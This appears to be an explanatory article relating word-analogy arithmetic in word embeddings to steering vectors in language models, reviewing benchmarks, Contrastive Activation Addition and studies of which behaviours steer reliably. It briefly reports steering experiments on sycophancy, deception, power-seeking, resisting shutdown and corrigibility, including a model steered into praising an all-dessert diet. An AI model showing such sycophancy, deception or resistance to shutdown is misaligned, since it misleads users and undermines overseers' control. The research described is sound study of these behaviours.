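# What failures of word-embedding analogy arithmetic predict about linear behaviour directions in language models

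## Word vectors, analogies and steering vectors

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred of them, that represents a word in a computer program. Programs learn these lists from large collections of text, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". They proposed that each relation between words, such as male to female or singular to plural, has its own offset, which is the difference between two words' vectors.

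Ten years later researchers were using much the same arithmetic inside large language models to change how they behave. They record a model's internal vectors on examples that show some behaviour, such as flattering the user, and on examples that don't. They then subtract one average from the other and add the result, called a steering vector, to the model's internal vectors while it produces text. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, call the analogies of word vectors the natural precursor of linear structure in language models. The two methods also fail in similar ways, since only some word relations have a usable offset and only some behaviours respond to a steering vector.

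### How counts become vectors

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) developed word2vec, the best-known program for making word vectors, at Google and described it in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. One version predicts a word from the words around it, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the middle word. Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a context word. It assigns a high probability to a context word when that word's context vector has a large dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) with the middle word's vector.

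Computing exact probabilities over a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words is slow. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) therefore introduced a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbouring words, the program also draws k random words, where k is between 2 and 20. Training then raises the dot product for the real pair and lowers it for pairs that use the random words.

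Nothing in this procedure looks like counting, but there is a table of counts underneath. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the best possible solution is when the vectors have enough dimensions to fit the data exactly. For a word w and a context word c it is

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k, where PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance, so a pair that occurs together eight times as often as by chance has a PMI of log 8. Real word vectors have far too few dimensions to fit the table of PMI values exactly, so they compress it. The training objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones.

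GloVe, the other standard method, starts from the counts openly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, began with ratios. In their corpus of 6 billion tokens, the word "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about a twelfth as likely. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratio was close to 1. So the ratio picks out what distinguishes ice from steam and cancels the rest. A ratio compares two words, and the natural way to compare two vectors is to subtract them, so they looked for vectors whose differences would reproduce the ratios. This leads to the equation

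w_i · c_k + b_i + b_k = log X_ik,

where X_ik is the number of times word k occurs near word i, and each b is a constant that belongs to one word. GloVe fits the equation to all the non-zero counts at once by least squares, with less weight on rare pairs.

Subtracting the equation for "steam" from the equation for "ice" shows that, if the fit is exact, the dot product of the offset with any context word is the logarithm of the ratio, apart from a constant. That logarithm is about 2.2 for "solid", −2.5 for "gas" and almost 0 for "fashion". The offset therefore records which contexts are likelier for one word than for the other, and by how much. "King" minus "queen" will equal "man" minus "woman" if every context has the same probability ratio for both pairs.

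### The analogy test and its two benchmarks

Testing whether offsets repeat requires a measure of closeness, usually cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

An analogy question has the form "a is to a* as b is to what?" In the notation of Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the answer is the word x that maximises

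cos(x, a* − a + b).

The standard analogy test, also called 3CosAdd, excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, while the unrestricted analogy test allows them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that word vectors have three entries, with Germany at (3, 1, 0), Berlin at (3, 1, 2) and France at (1, 3, 0). To answer "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?", we add the offset from Germany to Berlin, (0, 0, 2), to France and get (1, 3, 2). Paris, at (1, 4, 2), has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with that point, and Madrid, at (2, 2, 2), has 0.93. If these are the only candidates, the answer is Paris, which counts as correct. But the true offset from France to Paris is (0, 1, 2), which is not parallel to (0, 0, 2); the cosine between them is 0.89. An answer can count as correct even when the offsets differ, because the test requires only that the right word be more similar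 to the computed point than any other candidate is.

Most published scores come from two sets of analogy questions. Mikolov and colleagues released one of them, the Google set, with word2vec. Five of its 14 categories are semantic, such as country and currency (Angola, kwanza) or city and state (Chicago, Illinois), and nine are syntactic, such as adjective and adverb (rapid, rapidly) or singular and plural (mouse, mice). The researchers listed word pairs for each category by hand, then combined the pairs into 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. Only an exact match counts as correct, so a synonym of the right answer is marked wrong.

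The Google set is lopsided. As Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, noted, two of its five semantic categories cover the same relation, capital and country, and together they hold 56.72% of the semantic questions. A method that is good at capitals will look good at meaning in general. Their alternative is BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, with 40 relations of 50 word pairs each and 99,200 questions in all. There are ten relations of each of four types:

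- Inflectional relations link grammatical forms of one word: student and students, strong and stronger.
- Derivational relations build a new word from an old one: life and lifeless, create and recreate.
- Encyclopedic relations are facts about the world: Athens and Greece, fox and den, blood and red.
- Lexicographic relations are the ones a thesaurus lists: sofa and couch, sea and water, up and down.

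Unlike the Google set, BATS accepts more than one answer when several are correct (a dog is both a mammal and a canine). Its grammatical half also excludes words with more than one part of speech, because a form like "walks" can be a noun or a verb, and a single vector represents both.

The standard analogy test takes its offset from one pair of words, which gives a noisy estimate. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, got better results by averaging over many pairs. This averaged offset is the closest word-embedding counterpart to a steering vector.

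### Activations, probes and the linear representation hypothesis

Modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works in layers. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each, much as word2vec does for words. Each layer then updates every token's vector, partly by mixing in information from other tokens (attention) and partly by applying non-linear functions. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the activation into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model by current standards that is often used in steering research, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

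Researchers often use a linear probe to test whether an activation contains some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector, so if the probe works, they give a direction in activation space along which the property varies.

Probes, offsets and steering vectors all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adopt Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak form, in which some are. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, judges the strong form almost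 certainly false for transformers, and a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute it. The weak form is the one people rely on, but as Lee and colleagues point out, it is very hard to refute, and success with one concept in one model is little evidence about the next concept or model.

Whether a concept appears to have a linear direction can depend on how the experimenter defines it. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Nanda and colleagues on a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time. When the probes tested instead whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, in terms the researchers had not tried at first. A failed search for a direction can therefore mean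 either that no direction exists or that the experimenter labelled the examples in the wrong way, and the same is true of a failed attempt to steer a behaviour.

### Building a steering vector

The most studied method for making steering vectors is Contrastive Activation Addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It averages the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs of prompts to reduce noise, whereas an earlier method used a single pair. The team tested it on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (a model's willingness to let its developers change it).

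The experimenter starts with a set of two-choice questions. For corrigibility, one question is whether the model consents to its developers' wish that it use more slang and less formal language, with A for yes and B for no. The experimenter makes two prompts from each question, identical except for the last letter. The first ends with the answer that shows the behaviour (here A) and the second with the opposite answer (B). The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, records each activation at the answer letter in one chosen layer, and subtracts the second activation from the first. Because everything before the letter is the same, most of what the two activations have in common cancels.

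What remains still includes the plain difference between the letters A and B. To remove it, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomise which letter goes with the behaviour, so that over many questions the letters should average out. The steering vector is the mean of all the differences:

v = (1/N) × sum over the N questions of [ a(question, matching answer) − a(question, opposite answer) ],

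where a(…) is the activation at the chosen layer. The mean of the differences is equal to the difference of the means, so one gets the same v by averaging all the matching activations, averaging all the opposite ones and subtracting. As Braun notes, this makes the steering vector indifferent to how the examples are paired. Shuffle the pairs and v does not move. The same algebra holds for an averaged word offset: the mean country-to-capital offset is just the average capital minus the average country, whichever capital one pairs with whichever country.

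To use the vector, the experimenter multiplies it by a number λ, the multiplier, and adds it to the activations at the same layer while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + λv.

A positive λ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. Panickssery and colleagues presented Llama 2 with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added the sycophancy vector, and replied that it could not recommend such a diet when they subtracted it. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues added it only at the last token. Both groups tried all the layers and chose layer 13 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Large values of λ degrade the text, which limits how large the multiplier can be in practice.

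For each new question, Tan and colleagues compute a logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The effect of steering is the change in this difference. Suppose the two logits are 2.0 and 3.0 without steering (the numbers are invented). The difference is −1.0, so the model favours the other answer. If steering changes the logits to 2.8 and 2.6, the difference becomes +0.2, and the effect is +1.2. A negative effect means that the vector moved the model away from the behaviour, and the question is called an anti-steerable example.

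Tan and colleagues average the logit difference over a set of questions at each of seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line to the averages, and call its slope steerability. Because the slope is computed from averages, it can be positive even when many examples are anti-steerable. Braun uses the word more broadly, to cover both the size of the effect and how reliably it appears. The broader sense is more useful because someone steering a model has to care about the effect on the current input as well as the average.

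### The two procedures side by side

| | Word analogy | Contrastive Activation Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Word pairs, such as Germany and Berlin | One question with two opposite answers |
| Vector | Offset of one pair, or the average over many | Average difference over many pairs |
| What it is added to | The vector of a new word | Activations at one layer, on a new input |
| Scale | Fixed | Set by the multiplier |
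| Output | The nearest word by cosine similarity | Scores for possible next tokens, after the remaining layers |
| Success | The right word comes first | The logit difference rises |

Averaging a word offset over many pairs is nearly the same calculation as computing a steering vector. Both methods assume that one vector works for every case. If the step from country to capital were different for each country, or the step from candid to sycophantic were different for each question, an average would describe none of them well.

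Three differences, though, affect what one can infer from words to behaviours. The first is that a word relation usually maps each item to a particular partner. France has to lead to Paris, not just to capitals in general. A behaviour is more often an attribute that is present or absent, and steering succeeds if it moves the model towards that attribute at all. This is an easier test, so steering might work where the matching analogy test would fail. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because some word relations, such as male and female, are close to being attributes.

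Word vectors and steering vectors also differ in how they depend on context. In word2vec or GloVe, "flat" has the same vector wherever it appears, but in a transformer its activation depends on the words before it. A concept like truthfulness exists only at this contextual level. As Braun remarks, no fixed vector for "flat" could represent that "The world is flat" is false. A steering vector is therefore an average over the contexts in its training questions, and the same direction may not mean the same thing in a new context, which makes steering harder than analogy arithmetic in this respect.

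The last difference is what happens after the addition. In a word analogy, the only remaining step is to look up the nearest word. An activation steered at layer 13 of 32 still has to pass through more than half of the network, and those non-linear layers may amplify the change or cancel it. A direction can therefore represent a behaviour at layer 13 but have little effect on the answer, a failure that cannot occur in word analogies.

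Researchers have offered four main explanations for why analogy arithmetic fails on some relations. The tests may be flawed, so that scores depend on something other than the offset. A supposed relation may be only two groups of words, with no consistent pairing between them. The words may be too rare in the training text. Or the relation may not be a straight line in the vector space. The question is which of these also explain why some behaviours have an effective steering direction and others have none. Hardly any study has measured word analogies and steering vectors together, so most of the answer has to come from applying results about one to the other. The three differences determine how far each result applies.

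## Which relations and which behaviours have worked

Early scores for analogy arithmetic were high enough to suggest that it worked in general. Drozd and colleagues trained skip-gram with Mikolov's original software on about 5 billion words of English, and it scored 75.1% on the Google questions. GloVe scored 79.6%.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Gladkova and colleagues found only one study that reported results for each Google category, and accuracy there ranged from 10.53% to 99.41%. When they tested GloVe on BATS, vectors that had scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5%. Lee and colleagues describe a fall from 75% to below 30%, but they compare two different sets of GloVe vectors. Gladkova's comparison is cleaner because only the questions changed.

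### Accuracy by type of relation

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, ran the standard analogy test on six sets of word vectors and averaged the results within each of the four BATS types.

| Word vectors | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6% | 15.8% | 19.8% | 6.3% |
| GloVe | 64.5% | 16.7% | 28.1% | 8.0% |
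| dict2vec | 50.3% | 12.7% | 16.2% | 3.0% |
| Numberbatch | 36.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| BERT tokens | 56.8% | 28.8% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 tokens | 11.9% | 35.9% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Dict2vec and Numberbatch add knowledge from outside the training text, such as dictionary entries. The last two rows are the token vectors of BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers, before any layer has added context. Inflection has the highest accuracy by a wide margin in five of the six rows, and the thesaurus relations have the lowest in all six. The exception is GPT-2, which is three times as accurate on derivation as on inflection.

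The low scores for derivation surprised Gladkova and colleagues. Turning "life" into "lifeless" is as much a grammatical change as turning "student" into "students", and its spelling rule is just as regular.

They also published accuracy for each of the 40 relations, using their own vectors. They made these by compressing a table of PMI values with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method. The best set scored 22.1% overall, less than GloVe, but the easy and hard relations were mostly the same for both. The table gives the best and worst relation of each type.

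| Type | Best relation | Worst relation |
|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | student, students: 71% | following, follows: 20% |
| Derivational | create, recreate: 24% | life, lifeless: 0% |
| Encyclopedic | Athens, Greece: 77% | fox, den: 0% |
| Lexicographic | up, down: 33% | player, team: 0% |

The gaps within a type are as large as the gaps between types. Capitals score highest of all 40 relations and animals' homes score among the lowest, yet both count as encyclopedic. The other nine encyclopedic relations besides capitals average only 13%. Several are close to zero, including animals and their young (cat, kitten) at 2% and animals and their sounds (dog, bark) at 3%. Even the male–female relation (king, queen) reaches only 25%.

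Better settings do not fix the relations that fail. Gladkova and colleagues varied the window, the number of neighbouring words that count as context, from two to eight. Accuracy on regular plurals changed by 13 percentage points, but accuracy on animals' homes and on adding "-less" stayed at 0%.

Averaging the offset over many word pairs helps more, but unevenly. With skip-gram vectors, Drozd and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 69.8% on inflectional relations and from 26.5% to 34.6% on encyclopedic ones. Accuracy rose from 11.2% to 15.2% on derivational relations and from 9.1% to 9.6% on lexicographic ones. So noise in single pairs explains part of the shortfall on the relations where accuracy was already higher, but very little of it on the others.

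The vectors do contain some of the information that seemed to be missing. Drozd and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognise the right group of words (all words ending in "-ness", for example), then looked for the member most similar to the word in the question. Accuracy rose to 45.6% on derivational relations but only to 15.4% on lexicographic ones, perhaps because synonyms do not form a recognisable group.

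### How well the parallelogram fits human judgement

Geometrically, analogy arithmetic completes a parallelogram. If king, queen and man are three corners, woman should be the fourth. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed this idea in 1973, long before word2vec, as a theory of how people solve analogies, and it worked well on a small set of animal words. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths tested it again with word2vec and GloVe vectors in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020). Their data are useful here because people may disagree with the answer key that someone wrote for a benchmark.

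People often disagree about how to complete an analogy. The researchers asked online participants to complete analogies such as "lateness is to hurry as tiredness is to what?" and collected about 30 answers to each. On average, the most popular answer got about half of the responses. The researchers compared the parallelogram rule with a cruder rule, which ignores the first pair and ranks words by their similarity to the third word. Where the two rules ranked a human answer differently, the cruder rule placed it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% of the time with GloVe. The parallelogram rule did about as well as the cruder rule on the most popular answers and worse on the rest.

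People who have to complete an analogy quickly may just say the first related word they think of, so participants in a second experiment rated relations directly. They saw two word pairs and rated, from 1 to 7, how similar the relationship in one was to that in the other. The researchers kept the ratings of 665 people, covering ten kinds of relation, and checked whether two pairs got higher ratings when their offsets were more nearly parallel.

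The match was best for what linguists call case relations, here a person and the tool they use (farmer and tractor, conductor and baton). It failed completely for three other kinds:

- similar words, such as car and auto;
- contrasts, such as old and young;
- things paired with a quality they lack, such as harmony and discordant.

Disagreement among the raters did not explain these differences. Peterson and colleagues suggest that pairs of similar words have short offsets in common, whatever direction those offsets point. That makes sense, since there is no obvious reason why the offset from "car" to "auto" should point the same way as the offset from "buy" to "purchase".

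Two further experiments found that human ratings of how similar two word pairs are can depend on which pair comes first. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, so better word vectors could not fix this mismatch. People who saw "angry, smile" and then "exhausted, run" rated the pairs' similarity 4.76 on average, while people who saw them in the other order rated it 2.36. Of 500 comparisons, 75 changed significantly with the order, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

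Ratings also broke the rule for distances that two things close to a third cannot be very far from each other. People accept that nurse is to patient as mother is to baby, and that mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole, but not that nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole. Peterson and colleagues found clear violations in 9 of 12 such sets, which they had chosen for the purpose. A mother both cares for a baby and gave birth to it, and people use whichever relation fits the other pair, but a single offset between two fixed vectors has to represent both relations. Some analogy failures may therefore come from the assumption that a pair of words has one relation, rather than from a flaw in the vectors.

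### Steering on multiple-choice questions

Tan and colleagues (2024) studied the same question for steering vectors. Earlier studies had mostly reported average effects, often for a few behaviours. Tan's team used 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and measured the effect on each test question. Most of the datasets come from a collection in which a language model wrote about 1,000 questions for each of more than 100 traits. These datasets cover political and religious views, personality, and behaviours that matter for AI safety, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown.

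One behaviour that steered well was a form of corrigibility: willingness to accept a new goal that is neither more nor less dangerous than the current one. The effect varied between questions but was fairly close to typical for most of them. Myopia, or short-sighted planning, was among the behaviours that steered poorly. The effects on its questions fell into two clusters, both some way from the median, so the average represented neither. In some of the poorly steering datasets, the vector pushed one cluster the wrong way, and in many it pushed almost half of the examples the wrong way.

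Part of this variation arose because the models were easier to steer towards some answer tokens than others, whatever the behaviour, but much of it remained unexplained. The choice of layer did not explain it either. When the team searched all the layers again for the worst datasets, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used. They suggest that the datasets may be too small or too poor, that the model may not represent these behaviours linearly, or that the model may treat what people call one behaviour as several, which resembles the problem with mother and baby.

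*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured how often steering backfires on 36 multiple-choice datasets from the same collection, using the same Llama 2 model. About a third of all test examples were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector moved the model the wrong way. The share for a single dataset ranged from 3% to 50%. A vector is dependable at 3%, at least on questions of this form, but 50% is what one would expect of a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

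Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to build the vector. Some added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some added five worked examples, and some already contained the answer. Averaged over all the datasets, every version moved the model in the intended direction, and none was clearly better than the others. The choice of dataset mattered far more, and they traced the differences between datasets to the geometry of their activations.

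### Agreement between models

The same behaviours tend to steer well in different models. Tan and colleagues ranked the datasets by steerability in Llama and in Qwen, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.769, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. That is high for two models that differ in size, architecture and training data. In an appendix they added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, and the rankings again agreed closely for every pair of models.

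The correlation between the models fell to 0.586 when the team applied a vector built under one kind of prompt to questions under another. The team varied the prompts by adding text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as statements that humans were or were not watching the model. The ranking changed less within each model, with a correlation between ordinary and altered prompts of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen.

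Word vectors show the same kind of agreement, since mostly the same relations are easy for GloVe and for vectors made by singular value decomposition, even though the two come from different algorithms. The failures in both fields therefore cannot be due mainly to the quirks of one model.

Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, which is a narrower claim than that it is a property of the behaviour. They tested every model on the same questions, so if the questions about myopia were confusing or mixed two different things, every model would steer badly on them and the rankings would still agree. Braun's seven prompt types don't rule this out either, because they put different text around the same questions. To tell whether the behaviour or the dataset is hard to steer, one would need a second, independently written set of questions about each behaviour.

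### Steering free text

A multiple-choice test shows only whether the model's preference between two answers has shifted. Two later studies tested steered models on writing free text and grouped the behaviours by type.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. They built the vector for each behaviour from 200 examples, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the steered answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They compared these scores with the results of telling the model what to be ("You are a pirate").

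| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as sycophancy and deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A fifth kind, style and format, gave mixed results. Double spacing worked, while capital letters often came out worse than with a prompt.

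Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a disposition but cannot supply knowledge. A vector may make a model sound more anxious, but it can't add the facts of Marie Curie's life. Their results support only part of this conclusion, though it is plausible. In a separate experiment, they varied the multiplier from 1 to 20 and recorded the best score for each kind of behaviour. This time archetypes and style cues scored highest, personality traits and misalignment scored lower, and public figures again came last. The result for public figures therefore looks solid, but the order of the other kinds seems to depend on how one chooses the multiplier.

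The trait scores also overstate how well steering works, because a model can show a trait strongly while ignoring the question. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question fell from roughly 80 to 44.0.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used a stricter measure, counting an attempt as a success only if the response shows the concept and still answers the prompt coherently. They steered three models towards 150 concepts on 50 everyday prompts, at many strengths, and collected 1.4 million responses. A language model judged every response, and its judgements agreed well with human annotators' on a sample of 600.

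The researchers divided the concepts equally into three levels of abstraction. Low-level concepts concern the surface of the text, such as emojis, upper case, a reply in Japanese or exactly three bullet points. Middle-level concepts concern manner, such as a formal tone or a clarifying question. High-level concepts concern persona, topic and overall framing, such as answering as a lawyer would or bringing in physics.

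With difference-of-means vectors, the success rate was 9% to 12% for low-level concepts, 21% to 30% for middle-level ones and 20% to 27% for high-level ones, depending on the model. Vectors from a linear probe gave the same order in all three models. The rates are low partly because they appear to pool all the strengths the team tried, including many too weak to have any effect or strong enough to ruin the text, so the ranking of the levels is more informative than the rates.

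Fan and colleagues suggest that surface features are the hardest to steer because linear steering vectors capture them less well than richer concepts. The list of concepts points to a simpler reason for some of these features. It includes a reply of exactly four sentences, a reply that starts with "Let me", and others that the researchers kept even though they seemed impossible to steer. A steering vector gives the same push at every token, so it can't produce a set number of sentences or affect only the first word. This doesn't explain the difficulty with upper case or Japanese, which should apply throughout the reply.

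The three models have between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. The largest model in any of these four steering studies is Llama 3.1 70B, in Tan and colleagues' appendix. The results there agree across model sizes, which is some reason to think the ranking of behaviours would carry over to today's frontier models, though the success rates might not.

### Whether concreteness predicts success

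Among word analogies, inflections have the highest average score, though individual inflections range from 20% to 71%, and thesaurus relations have the lowest. Outside inflection, grammatical and concrete relations don't reliably score higher than abstract ones. Adding "-less" is grammatical and scores 0%. The relation between an animal and its home, such as a fox and its den, is concrete and also scores 0%. Opposites such as "up" and "down" are more abstract than pairings of things with their colours, such as "blood" and "red", yet opposites score 33% and colours 18%.

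Concrete behaviours are not generally easier to steer than abstract ones. Fan and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with their most concrete targets the hardest to steer in all three models. In Tan's datasets, two abstract behaviours, accepting a neutral change of goal and being short-sighted about plans, rank near opposite ends for steerability.

Refusal is the clearest counterexample. It is abstract, because a refusal can take almost any wording and depends on what the request means, yet steering works well on it. Lee and colleagues' survey lists refusal, along with sycophancy and truthfulness, among the behaviours for which researchers have reported a linear direction, and Fan and colleagues cite several earlier studies that changed refusal by steering.

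The studies measure success so differently that one can compare only their rankings, not their percentages. In free text, an abstract behaviour such as formality has many acceptable forms, so imprecise steering can still succeed, whereas a requirement for exactly three bullet points allows only one. Abstract behaviours may therefore do better partly because their tests are easier to pass.

Results for word relations inside language models are closer to the word-vector record. According to Lee and colleagues' survey, Park and colleagues found linear directions in the last layer of Llama 2 7B for plurals, gender, and countries and their capitals, but not for parts and wholes. On BATS, plurals and capitals were among the relations with the highest scores, while parts and wholes (car, engine) scored 3%. Gender fits this pattern less well, since it scored 25% on BATS. So the reversal between the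 two records probably has more to do with the change from relations to behaviours than with the change from word vectors to transformers.

A different pattern fits the results for both relations and behaviours somewhat better. Targets tend to do well when a general shift is enough, such as making a noun plural or a tone more formal, and badly when they require particular content, such as the right home for an animal, the facts of Marie Curie's life or an exact number of sentences. Capitals are an exception to this pattern too, since every country needs its own city, yet no other relation in Gladkova's table scores higher.

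## When one offset can serve a whole relation

Some relations cannot be represented by a constant offset, however good the word vectors are. Suppose that adding an offset r to any word gives its synonym, so that sofa + r = couch. Synonymy is symmetric, meaning it holds in both directions, so couch + r = sofa too. Adding r twice therefore gives back the original vector, so r must be zero and the two words must have the same vector. The same argument applies to any symmetric relation, including antonymy, where it would absurdly require "up" and "down" to share a vector.

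Many-to-one relations have a different problem. Chicago and Springfield are both in Illinois. If Chicago + r = Illinois and Springfield + r = Illinois, then Chicago and Springfield are the same point, and so is every other city in the state. Both arguments appear in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation* (2015) and come from research on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Chicago is in Illinois". TransE, a well-known method in that field, represents each relation as an offset. *RotatE* (2019) points out that TransE has to give every symmetric relation an offset of zero, which pushes the related items together.

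Real offsets are never exact, so the size of the error matters. If the vectors for Chicago and Springfield are a distance D apart, adding the same offset to both must miss Illinois by at least D/2 for one of them. That error can be tolerable if cities in the same state have similar vectors. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) trained skip-gram on Wikipedia, and the standard analogy test still gave the right state for 74.4% of the Google questions about cities.

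A single offset works less well for symmetric relations. If "sofa" and "couch" are D apart, any offset must miss by at least D in one direction or the other, so no offset makes the larger error smaller than adding nothing would. This fits the low scores for synonyms, but opposites reached 33% on BATS, probably because the benchmark lists each pair in only one order. If that order is consistent, say from the positive word to the negative one, the tested relation is no longer symmetric and can have an offset. The offsets point in opposite directions and cancel in the average if the order is arbitrary.

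### Independent attributes

Even where the algebra allows a constant offset, something must make it the same for every pair. Pennington and colleagues guessed that two pairs have the same offset if their probability ratios match for every context word, and Ethayarajh and colleagues proved this for skip-gram. The proof assumes that the vectors fit the PMI table exactly, so the dot product of an offset with any context vector is the logarithm of a probability ratio. If the ratios match, the two offsets have the same dot product with every context vector, and they must be identical if the context vectors span the whole space. Conversely, identical offsets imply matching ratios. The proof does not explain why the ratios should match in ordinary text.

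Korchinski and colleagues propose that each word is a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and that each attribute independently affects which words occur nearby. For two words i and j,

P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) = F₁(i, j) × F₂(i, j) × … × F_d(i, j),

where d is the number of attributes and the factor F_k depends only on the two words' values for attribute k. The logarithm of the left side is the PMI. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the PMI is a sum with one term per attribute. Changing one attribute of a word changes one term, by an amount that doesn't depend on the word's other attributes, so parallelograms are exact.

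An invented example with two attributes, rank and gender, shows how this works. Suppose two words occur together 1.6 times as often as by chance if both are royal, and 0.4 times as often if only one is. For gender, the factors are 1.5 for a match and 0.5 for a mismatch. An attribute has no effect if either word is neutral in it. "Throne" is royal but neutral in gender, "dress" is female but neutral in rank, and "tiara" is both royal and female. Multiplying the factors gives the following table.

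| | throne | dress | tiara |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| woman | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| king | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| queen | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Going from "man" to "king" multiplies the three numbers by 4, 1 and 4, and so does going from "woman" to "queen". In base-2 logarithms both offsets are (2, 0, 2).

When two attributes interact, so that the effect of one depends on the other, the offset depends on the starting word. Suppose royalty makes "tiara" likelier only for women. The figure for "king" and "tiara" drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the same as for "man", and nothing else changes. The offset from "man" to "king" becomes (2, 0, 0), while the offset from "woman" to "queen" remains (2, 0, 2), and the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.71. King − man + woman is then exactly as far from "queen" as from "woman".

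The parallel differences also depend on the logarithm. In the original table, without the interaction, the raw differences are (1.2, 0, 0.6) for the men and (1.2, 0, 1.8) for the women, which are not parallel. The model therefore predicts that vectors built from logarithms should do better at analogies than those built from raw ratios. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on the Google questions, using Wikipedia counts and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Logarithms did better, and their accuracy levelled off as the team added dimensions.

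They also deleted every co-occurrence of the tested pairs, such as "king" with "queen", from the Wikipedia counts, and accuracy hardly fell. The model predicts this too, because an offset depends on how two words relate to the whole vocabulary, and the deleted entries are a tiny part of the table. In simulations, analogies still worked despite random noise and the removal of 85% of the words, so attributes needn't be perfectly independent. But a systematic interaction like the one with "tiara" may not cancel across a large vocabulary the way random errors tend to.

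The model can explain why one offset works for capitals, even though each country has a different one. "France" and "Paris" share whatever attributes make a word French, so the offset only has to turn a country into a city. When the relation is between an animal and its home, few of the attributes of "fox" carry over to "den", and the change is unlikely to match the one from "bee" to "hive". This is an interpretation, because Korchinski and colleagues did not measure how far each relation departs from independence and compare that with its accuracy. Their tests therefore support the model as an account of the successes more than of the failures. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out words with several meanings and attributes that form a hierarchy. Its yes-or-no attributes also don't cover the curved representations that *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model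 representations* (2026) derives from similar counts.

### Two rival theories

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer an explanation based on how often the words of an analogy occur with each other. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y).

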